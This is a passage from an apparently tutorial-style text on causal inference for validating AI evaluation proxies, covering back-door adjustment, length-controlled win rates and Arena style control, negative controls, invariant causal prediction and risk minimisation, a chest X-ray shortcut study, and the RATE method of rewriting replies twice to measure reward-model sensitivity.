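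The name comes from Pearl's back-door criterion, which tells an evaluator which variables to adjust for. A back-door path is any route through the graph from M to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into M, such as M ← U → Y. A set of variables satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that M influences. Holding a common cause fixed blocks a path that runs through it, and so does holding fixed an intermediate step. On the path

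score ← judge's prompt ← date → familiarity → success,

adjusting for any one of the three middle variables is enough. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to measure every common cause, as long as something measured lies on each path.

Unlike a common cause, a common effect blocks the path on which its two arrows meet. Holding it fixed opens that path. Adjusting for every variable in the database is therefore a mistake, because it can open paths that were already blocked.

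### Stratification, regression and weighting

Stratification, the method used in the table, is one of several ways to calculate the adjusted figure. It computes success rates separately for easy and hard tasks, then averages them, weighted by the overall proportion of each type. It makes few assumptions but needs enough cases in every cell. Ten two-valued variables produce 1,024 strata, so 5,000 cases would average fewer than five per stratum.

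Regression can adjust for more variables by assuming a formula that relates them to the outcome. Regressing success on the verdict alone gives 0.27 + 0.56 × pass. Adding difficulty gives 0.2 + 0.7 × easy + 0 × pass. Some confounding will remain if the formula is wrong, for instance if it assumes a straight line when the effect of difficulty is curved.

Weighting rebalances the sample without changing the outcome model. Each case gets a weight of 1/P(m | u), where P(m | u) is the probability of its verdict given its difficulty. The 90 easy passes each get a weight of 1/0.9 and stand for 100 tasks, and the 10 hard passes each get a weight of 10 and also stand for 100. The weighted success rate among passes is (90 + 20)/200 = 55%, as before. Ten cases now make up half the weighted sample, so the estimate is noisier. Chatbot Arena's operators accepted a similar loss of precision when they began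 weighting comparisons inversely to how often they occurred, so that rarely seen models would count equally. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that this widened the confidence intervals.

All three methods need a good measurement of the common cause. Suppose the company in Model A adjusts for an annotator's rating of easiness, which equals U plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The score and the rating are then equally accurate measures of U, so the regression gives them equal weight. The score's apparent effect falls only from 0.8 to 0.44, although its true effect is zero.

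In studies of whether judges favour their own replies, a judge that gives its own replies higher scores may be biased, or may simply write better replies. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by regressing each judge's scores on human ratings of the same replies plus a term for the judge's own replies. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge's score rises by 0.8 for each unit of quality, and its own replies get an extra 0.25. If that judge's replies were 0.3 units worse than everyone else's, its average scores for its own replies and for the others would be almost equal (0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01), and a comparison of averages would miss the bias.

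In a study of 5,364 replies from nine models, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias, and Llama 3 8B showed negative self-bias. All three human raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the ratings are noisy, adjusting for them will leave some real difference in quality that looks like favouritism, at least for judges that write better replies than average.

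### Length-controlled win rates and style control

The best-known adjustments in language-model evaluation are for answer length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its reply. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the win rate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, has a win rate of 50% against its own ordinary replies. This rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

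Their correction is a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, they set the length difference to zero for every instruction and averaged the predicted probabilities. The result estimates what the win rate would be if the model's replies were as long as the baseline's.

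With this correction, the detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 scored 51.6% and 41.9%. Models that write short replies moved up the ranking. One older version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places, while several open models with long replies fell eight places.

Chatbot Arena made a similar change for human votes. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. It divides each difference in length by the combined length of the two replies, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect.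 After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena, as the site is now called, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

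Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the chat. The operators' latest additions, in May 2026, were terms to adjust for these two preferences. Unlike length, the side of the screen and the earlier conversation are not part of the competing models' replies, so adjusting for them is unlikely to remove real differences in quality.

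### Is length a common cause or a mediator?

Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call it a confounder, although their regressions are nearly the same. The right description depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether its judge's score reflects anything useful besides length, length is a common cause of score and success, so it makes sense to compare replies of equal length. If the question is which of two models people prefer, length is a mediator, because the model affects the length of the reply, which affects the vote.

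Adjusting for a mediator can remove a real effect. Suppose the table of easy and hard tasks had the same numbers, but the "easy" row was relabeled "the customer followed every step" and the "hard" row "the customer gave up partway". Suppose also that clear instructions earn a pass and make customers follow every step, and that nothing else connects the verdict with success. The features that earn a pass would then raise success from 27% to 83%, an effect of 56 percentage points, but stratifying by whether customers followed the steps would still give an effect of zero. Adjustment is wrong here, although it was right for task difficulty and the data are identical.

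A length-controlled win rate estimates the effect of switching models while holding length fixed, which epidemiologists call a controlled direct effect. This estimate is useful if the extra length is padding, but if a model's replies are longer because they include a step that others leave out, the adjustment penalises the model for being helpful. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Experiments that change length but not content would help determine which case applies.

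Dubois and colleagues supported their adjustment by showing that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 38 models and the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. Arena also did not yet adjust for style, and its voters rewarded length too. Closer agreement with them suggests that the judge had overvalued length compared with human voters, but it doesn't show how much length helps someone who needs a correct answer. The adjusted score's reduced sensitivity to prompts for longer or shorter replies is better evidence, because it comes from deliberately changing the model's behaviour.

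### Other ways adjustment can fail

**Unmeasured causes.** If no one recorded how experienced the customers were, the company can't compare equally experienced customers. Adjusting for difficulty alone may reduce the bias, but it can make the estimate worse if the two causes bias it in opposite directions.

Selection can also bias an estimate that correctly adjusts for common causes. Suppose the verdict has no effect, as in the original table, but the company learns about success only from customers who answer a survey. Customers who got a polished, passing reply and still failed are annoyed, and 60% of them answer. Only 20% of the others do. Among survey responses about easy tasks, the success rate is 75% for passes and 90% for fails. For hard tasks, it is 8% for passes and 20% for fails. Averaged over the two difficulty levels, a pass appears to lower success by about 14 percentage points,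 even though the company has adjusted for difficulty, the only common cause.

Real feedback is selective in similar ways. Arena doesn't use votes from converted chats when the user skips the vote, so its data describe people who had a clear preference. When users choose their own model, the reasons for their choice may also affect their success.

Adjustment requires every value of the proxy to occur at every level of the variables being adjusted for, a condition statisticians call positivity. Suppose the judge had passed every easy task and failed every hard one. The formula uses the success rate of hard tasks that passed, and there would be none. We couldn't tell from the data whether difficulty or the verdict explained the difference in success rates.

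A regression can hide this problem because it still produces an estimate by extrapolating into the gap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model produced both long and short replies, so its length-controlled win rates may be wrong for some models. The paper suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when either kind is missing.

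Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the gap. They cut GPT-4's replies down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and extrapolated from the few good replies. A penalty that keeps the length coefficient small reduced this to 12.2%. Stratifying replies by whether they were longer or shorter than the baseline's did much worse, as truncation then raised the win rate by 40.8 percentage points.

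### Negative controls and sensitivity analysis

An evaluator can't list causes nobody has thought of, but can sometimes detect them with a negative control. This is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, but the suspected common causes would still produce a correlation. If a correlation appears, something is confounding the data.

When an assistant drafts several replies and sends only one, the unsent drafts can serve as a negative control. The judge can score them, but they can't have affected the customer's success because the customer never saw them. In the table of easy and hard tasks, verdicts on unsent drafts would predict success exactly as well as verdicts on the replies customers read, with the same split of 83% against 27%. An evaluator who saw this would know that the correlation came from the tasks, even without having recorded their difficulty.

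Another option is to replace the outcome with an earlier one, such as whether the customer solved their previous problem. Today's reply can't have affected that. But a negative control detects only causes it shares with the main comparison, so a zero result is reassuring only if the evaluator can name the causes it should have detected.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain a result. Suppose that, in a real dataset, passed replies still have a success rate 12 percentage points higher after the company has adjusted for difficulty. The company suspects that experienced customers write better questions and also succeed more often. Let experience raise the chance of success by c, and let the share of experienced customers be higher by d among passes than among fails at the same difficulty. If experience helps equally whatever the verdict,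 then

observed difference = true effect + c × d.

In the table of easy and hard tasks, difficulty has c = 0.7 and d = 0.8, and their product is the entire gap of 0.56. Experience would have to explain away only 0.12. If d were 0.4, then c = 0.3 would be enough, which seems plausible for a technical product. If d were only 0.1, c would have to be 1.2, which is impossible because c is a difference between two probabilities. The company could survey a few hundred customers to estimate d.

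The negative control can help estimate how much of the difference is due to confounding. Suppose customers with passed replies were also 8 percentage points more likely to have solved their previous problem. If experience mattered as much then as it does now, it accounts for about 8 of the 12 points, leaving an effect of 4. The formula also assumes that experience helps equally under either verdict. Sensitivity analysis still requires causal assumptions, but it replaces "there might be confounding" with a specific numerical claim that people can dispute.

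### Studies of published models

Adjustment is especially difficult when the rows are whole models. Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice in order to see what one change does, so many of them compare models that others have already published. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine what this saving costs. They treat each question about training as a question about a causal effect: how would an outcome change if developers made one change to a given training recipe and kept the rest? They then ask about four kinds of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences:

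- Statistical validity: is the estimate reliable, given the size of the sample?
- Internal validity: does it reflect a causal effect?
- External validity: does the effect carry over to the recipe of interest?
- Construct validity: do the treatment and outcome in the study match those in the question?

In this scheme, replacing an outcome with a proxy is a matter of construct validity. König and colleagues call a proxy outcome valid if the treatment has the same effect on it as on the target outcome. This is a strict form of causal validity for a single change, since the two effects must be equal, not just related by a known rule.

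They consider internal validity the main weakness of studies that compare published models, and calendar time is their leading example. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, and it is tempting to credit their architectures. But over the same years, developers also tuned their training data more closely to the benchmarks' tasks. The graph is

architecture ← calendar time → training data → benchmark score,

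so architecture and score would correlate even if architecture made no difference.

By the back-door criterion, evaluators could adjust for the training data or for the date. Developers often keep the composition of their training data secret, so adjusting for it is impossible for many models. Adjusting for the date requires old and new architectures from the same period, and few periods will have both if nearly every developer switched at about the same time. König and colleagues note that adjustment makes positivity harder to satisfy, because every treatment must then occur within every stratum. Evaluators could also give all the models the same training on the benchmark's task before comparing them.

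Some developers add to the problem by testing many variants of a model privately and publishing only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above their average. This makes the design choices that developer favours look better than they are.

Any simple comparison of published models relies on exchangeability, which means that the models that received a treatment don't differ systematically from those that didn't. Formally, the score Y(a) that a model would have under treatment a must be independent of the treatment it actually received. Suppose that models with a new architecture average 70 on a benchmark and models with the old one average 60. Exchangeability implies that the old models would also have averaged 70 if their developers had used the new architecture. Nobody observed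 that average, and the published data would be the same whether it was 60, 70 or 80.

After adjustment, the evaluator has to assume exchangeability among models with the same date or the same training data. This assumption still can't be tested, because the scores needed to test it are missing. A negative control can provide evidence against exchangeability, but only if the evaluator knows from outside the data that a certain effect must be zero. König and colleagues conclude that exchangeability can be assessed only through experiments or prior knowledge of how the data arose, and that most studies of published models have ignored the issue. They don't estimate how large the resulting errors are, so a particular finding about architectures may still be correct.

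## Checking whether the relation holds in different environments

Adjustment works only for common causes that somebody has thought of and measured. Comparing different settings within the existing data, called environments, can expose a common cause that nobody has thought of. The company with the AI assistant might compare countries, months or types of customer, while someone studying published models might compare model families.

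The evaluator regresses the outcome on the proxy separately in each environment, then compares the slopes, the intercepts and the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted outcomes). If the proxy's features cause the outcome and nothing else connects the two, the same equation should hold in every environment, however much the scores vary. If a common cause produces the correlation, the fitted line depends on how much the common cause and the noise vary, so it tends to differ between environments where those amounts differ.

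### A slope that changes and a slope that doesn't

A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. In the common-cause model (Model A), M = U + e and Y = U + e′, so the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Suppose engineers in a second country try out several writing styles, which raises the variance of e from 0.25 to 1. The covariance is still 1, but the variance of the score M rises to 2, so the slope falls to 0.5.

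In Model B, clear instructions help solve problems, and Y = 0.8M + v. Suppose the clarity of instructions varies more in the second country, so that the score again has a variance of 2. The covariance rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the slope is still 0.8.

| | Model A, first country | Model A, second country | Model B, first country | Model B, second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of score | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
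| Covariance with success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Slope | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual variance | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

We can distinguish the two models using data from the second country but not the first. The correlation changes under both models, so comparing correlations across environments would be the wrong test.

Comparing the slope alone isn't enough either. If customers in the second country ask easier questions and the average of U rises by 1, the slope in Model A stays at 0.8 but the intercept moves from 0 to 0.2. If the variances of U and e both double, the slope and intercept stay the same, but the residual variance rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

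Small samples can hide a difference in slope between environments. With 100 cases per country, the standard error of the difference between the slopes in Model A is about 0.09, so the check would usually detect a drop of 0.3. With ten cases per country, the standard error is about 0.27, and the confounded proxy would usually pass the check. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference is therefore better than saying that the slopes "did not differ significantly".

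### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding the causes of an outcome among a list of candidates. They assume that for some set of candidates S, the same equation holds in every environment:

Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε,

where the error ε always has the same distribution and is independent of the variables X_S. The candidates themselves may vary in any way. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no hidden common cause links them to Y and the environments don't act on Y directly.

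The procedure has four steps:

1. List every subset of the candidates, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the regression of Y on it is the same in every environment. One version predicts each environment's outcomes from a regression fitted to the others. A faster one fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.
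3. Discard the subsets that fail at a chosen significance level, such as 5%.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

Several subsets may pass, so the last step keeps only the variables they all share. The set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95%, and when it does, every variable shared by all the passing subsets is a true cause. The chance of reporting even one false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many subsets the evaluator tests.

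Suppose Model A holds and the company has recorded both the score M and easiness U. If the second country differs only in having noisier scores, success has the same distribution in both countries, so the empty set passes and the procedure reports no causes. If the second country also has easier questions, the empty set and M alone both fail. U alone passes, and so does the pair of M and U, because the regression gives M a coefficient of zero. U is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the procedure correctly reports easiness as a cause. If the company hadn't recorded easiness, every subset would fail, and the company would learn only that the score doesn't explain success by itself.

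With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the procedure identifies no causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, notes that the procedure can also miss true causes when the environments disturb too few of the relevant mechanisms. In Peters and colleagues' simulations of 100 scenarios, it kept the rate of false findings at or below 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise.

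The evaluator doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but must not define them by the outcome or by anything the outcome affects. For example, the evaluator can divide customers by country if country influences success only through the candidate causes, but can't divide them by whether they later renewed their subscription, because successful customers are more likely to renew.

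### Environments that act on the outcome

The most important assumption is that the function that produces the outcome Y and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls this modularity. Suppose the second country has a telephone line that solves customers' problems after a bad reply. Success there is higher at every score, so the intercept changes, and even a score whose features really help customers will fail the test.

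Peters and colleagues argue that under violations like this, the procedure usually loses its power to find causes without identifying false ones. For cases where only a few environments act on the outcome, they also describe a weaker test that accepts a subset if it passes in all the other environments.

Some related methods can select an effect of the outcome instead of its cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses methods that look for a predictor with the same average error in every environment. In its example, one variable causes the outcome and another is an effect of it. If only the outcome's noise changes between environments, the equal-error predictor uses the effect and ignores the cause. The company could have this problem if its judge scores how grateful the customer's last message is. Suppose the score is M = Y + w, where Y is success and w is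 noise with the same distribution in every country. Using M to predict Y then gives the same average error in every country, although raising the score does nothing for customers. Comparing the slopes from regressing Y on M in each country would reveal the problem, because the slope changes with the variance of Y.

### When a hidden common cause remains

A proxy that affects the outcome can still fail the test if the two also share a hidden cause. In the earlier example, M = U + e and Y = 0.4M + 0.5U plus noise. When the variance of e rises from 0.25 to 1, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.65, so the proxy fails the test even though its effect is 0.4 in both countries. *Outstrumental Variable Regression* (2026) notes more generally that with hidden confounding, neither separate regressions nor a pooled one will usually recover the effect.

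The change between environments can still reveal it. The covariance of score and success is 1 in the first country and 1.3 in the second, while the variance of the score is 1.25 and 2. Dividing one change by the other gives

(1.3 − 1)/(2 − 1.25) = 0.4,

which is the true effect. The common cause adds the same 0.5 to the covariance in both countries, so it cancels out. The same calculation gives 0 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a method called BACKSHIFT that extends this reasoning to many variables at once. The calculation is valid only if the extra variation in the score is unrelated to the common cause and nothing else about the outcome changes. That is nearly an experiment, except that nobody assigned the variation at random.

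### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A confounded proxy will pass the test if the relevant factor is the same in every environment. Suppose the company compares northern and southern customers, and both groups ask equally varied questions and get equally varied replies. The slope in Model A is then 0.8 in both regions. Adding twenty similar regions would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't make the test harder to pass.

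Evaluators should therefore pick environments where they expect the suspected common cause or the noise in the proxy to differ. Choosing them takes knowledge of the subject. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) repeats the philosopher Federica Russo's warning that there is no "golden recipe" for doing so.

A relation can also fail this check and still be causal. In the earlier example of experts and beginners, higher-scoring replies help only the beginners, so the slopes differ between the groups even though the effect on beginners is real. The right response is to estimate the effect separately for each group.

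The relation can also fail because the judge's accuracy changes. Suppose Model B holds in both countries, but the judge is less consistent in the second, which adds random error of variance 0.75 to the recorded score. The variance of the score is then 2, its covariance with success is 1 and the slope is 0.5. These numbers all match the column for Model A in the second country, so the evaluator can't tell from these data whether there is a common cause or a real effect measured less accurately. Having the judge score the same replies twice would show how much of the variation is random error. Whatever the reason for a failure, the evaluator shouldn't use the slope from one environment to make predictions in another.

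### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind in medicine, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network scored each image for pneumonia, and the outcome was a label based on radiologists' reports. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that an image with pneumonia scores higher than one without it.

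A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, correctly identified it for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image also indicated which hospital it came from.

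The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than inside either training hospital. The drop from 0.931 therefore seems to reflect the loss of a shortcut more than trouble reading unfamiliar images. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the prevalence themselves. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on test patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 at the training hospitals and lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

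Testing in more hospitals won't expose a confounder that exists in all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to detect the condition might learn to detect the tube instead. It could then do well wherever doctors treat the condition this way, and still miss patients who don't have a tube yet.

The relation can also change within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set collected at the same institution up to January 2022.

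Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, found a similar weakness in language-model evaluation. They studied scores that people validate against a proxy label, such as a keyword match, instead of the real outcome. On questions from the benchmark HotpotQA, they changed only the length of the opening passage that both the score and the proxy label used. With 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy label than against the correctness of the answer, which it predicted no better than chance. From 120 characters onwards, the gap was at most 0.045. The score matched the proxy label best at 50 characters, where it was worst at predicting correctness, so someone who validated it only at that length and only against that label would have overestimated how well it predicted correctness.

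### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate variables, but an image or a text is just pixels or words. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the variables as well. Their method, IRM, trains a function Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that predicts the outcome from those features:

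minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment e,

where R_e is the average error in environment e. Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the constraint. Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the predictions slightly would reduce the error in some environment.

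Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cause X₁, an outcome Y = X₁ + noise and an effect X₂ = Y + noise. The variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both, so IRM should choose X₁. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the residual variance changes, whereas IRM requires only that the average outcome, given the features, stay the same.

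In their best-known test, Colored MNIST, a model must say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that goes by shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test, so a model that relies on colour does well in training and then gets most of the test wrong. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports that IRM reached 66.8% accuracy with these training environments, and 72.2% when colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.

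### Proofs, benchmarks and replies

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In their linear model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while d others relate to it differently in different environments. IRM is sure to find the right predictor only if there are more than d training environments, so 50 unstable features would require at least 51. With d or fewer, some combination of the unstable features has the same best weight in every training environment. A predictor that uses this combination satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the correct one, so IRM selects it.

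If evaluators build a proxy from many features and keep adjusting the weights until the slope matches in five customer groups, the match is weak evidence. They should set aside another group and test the finished proxy on it.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves correctly on almost all the training data but matches the ordinary, shortcut-using predictor on unfamiliar inputs. IRM's penalty is nearly the same for this predictor as for one that behaves correctly everywhere. The proof shows that such a predictor can satisfy the practical objective almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will usually find one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds that IRMv1 can do worse than ordinary training even on very simple problems, because its penalty is weaker than the full constraint.

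IRM's results outside the original examples were also disappointing. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the inventors' own code to a different set of coloured digits, and IRM never beat ordinary training. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a case study on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM brought little improvement. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), results on the benchmarks DomainBed and WILDS suggest that model selection, data coverage and tuning all algorithms equally can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

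Some defenders of IRM blame its poor results on how researchers solved the optimisation problem. In one version of Colored MNIST, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.69 for IRMv1. A model that always gives both answers a 50% chance also has a loss of 0.69, so the penalty had apparently removed everything the model could use, including the shortcut. A different optimiser reduced IRMv1's loss to 0.47, and a modified objective reduced it to 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a model protected from the shortcut. However, these data are synthetic, and researchers know what the shortcut is and make sure that it varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers, also varies the strength of the shortcuts on purpose, because IRM depends on that variation.

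Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now concedes that there was limited evidence that it outperformed ordinary training. He argues that a single label per example carries too little information to reveal which mechanism a model is using, but that the long outputs of language models may carry enough. He suggests asking a model the same question in several contexts, such as the perspectives of different medical specialists, and keeping what the answers have in common. He offers this as a sketch, without experiments, and notes that one model's contexts are not independent sources, because an error that runs through all its training data may appear in every answer.

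## Editing one attribute and scoring again

An evaluator who compares environments depends on whatever differences the data happen to contain. A more direct method is to change one attribute of a reply, such as its length, and have a judge or a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) score it again. No customer has to see the edited reply, and the evaluator can score as many versions as the budget allows.

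Editing one attribute and scoring again measures Δ_M, the edit's effect on the proxy, but not Δ_Y, its effect on the outcome. Sometimes the evaluator knows Δ_Y from the kind of edit they made. For example, repeating a sentence in a troubleshooting answer won't make the answer more likely to fix the user's printer. Otherwise, someone has to measure Δ_Y.

### Comparing averages and comparing versions

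Suppose the company wants to know whether its judge gives higher scores to long replies. The obvious approach is to divide past replies into long (W = 1) and short (W = 0) and compare their mean scores:

naive difference = E(M | W = 1) − E(M | W = 0).

Suppose the judge gives 80 to replies that solve the problem and 70 to replies that don't, whatever their length. If 80% of long replies and 40% of short ones solve the problem, long replies average 78 and short ones 74. The naive difference is 4 points, although length has no effect on the score.

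The average treatment effect compares each reply with another version of itself:

average treatment effect = E(M(1) − M(0)),

where M(1) is the score the reply would get if it were long and M(0) the score it would get if it were short, with everything else the same. In the example this is zero. The evaluator can also average over only the replies that were short to begin with, to find out whether lengthening them would raise their scores, or over only the long ones, to find out whether cutting them would lower their scores. The two answers can differ.

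A naive comparison can also make a scorer appear to have an ability it lacks. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of benchmark datasets, found that six surface features could separate right from wrong answers in HaluEval QA with an AUC of 0.973, mainly because the answers differed in length. On that benchmark, a judge that responded only to length could seem excellent at recognising truth.

### Rewriting twice

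In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model make the edits. They gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Adjust this answer so it's longer" and told it to change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The rewriter changes more than the target attribute. When GPT-4o shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. When it lengthened informal answers from an internet forum, it corrected their spelling, laid them out neatly and made them slightly more formal. If the reward model gives tidy text higher scores, comparing an original with its rewrite measures the combined effect of length and tidiness.

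RATE deals with this by rewriting each reply a second time:

1. Label each reply as long or short.
2. Have the language model change the length. This gives the first rewrite.
3. Have the same model change the length back. This gives the second rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites, subtract the short one's score from the long one's, and average the differences over all replies.

The original's score doesn't enter the calculation. Both of the texts compared have been through the rewriter, so both are tidy.

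Suppose extra length adds 1 point to a reply's score, tidiness adds 3, and rewriting an untidy reply also makes it tidy. A short, untidy reply scores 50. Its long rewrite scores 54, and its short second rewrite scores 53. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives a length effect of 4, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 1. A long, untidy reply scores 51 and its short rewrite scores 53, so comparing them gives a length effect of −2, which has the wrong sign. The long second rewrite scores 54, so comparing the two rewrites again gives 1.

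Reber and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of forum explanations, with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Averaging those scores gives:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short originals | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Four long originals | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

With a single rewrite, length appears to raise the score by 0.029 in the short answers and 0.009 in the long ones. With two rewrites, the effects are 0.004 and roughly zero. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but the difference shows how much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriter. Reber and colleagues also got very different estimates from the two methods on the full dataset.

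### The two assumptions

The proof that RATE is unbiased divides a text's attributes into the target W, the attributes Z that rewriting doesn't change (such as topic and language), and the attributes ξ that it changes by accident (such as spelling and layout). The proof makes two assumptions.

**The accidental changes add to the score separately.** The score must have the form f(W, Z) + g(ξ), so that tidiness changes the score by the same amount in long and short replies.

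The accidental changes in both rewrites come from the same distribution. That distribution may depend on the rewriter, but not on the direction of the edit or how many times the text has been rewritten.

For a long original, the difference between the second and first rewrites is then

f(1, Z) + g(ξ″) − f(0, Z) − g(ξ′).

Since ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, the g terms cancel on average, leaving f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of length.

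Either assumption can fail. If the reward model gives 2 extra points to replies that are both long and tidy, lengthening an untidy reply still adds only 1 point, but RATE will estimate 3 because it compares only tidy replies. Or suppose the first rewrite fixes half of the untidiness and the second fixes the rest. For the short reply that scored 50, the first rewrite, which is long, then scores 52.5, and the second, which is short again, scores 53, so RATE estimates an effect of −0.5 when the true effect is 1.

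Reading a sample of the rewrites can reveal other problems. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of neutral questions, it turned "always the same size" into "annoyingly the same size". It also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. Reber and colleagues warn that models with safety training tend to resist making a reply less helpful, which makes helpfulness harder to test than length.

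### Tests of RATE

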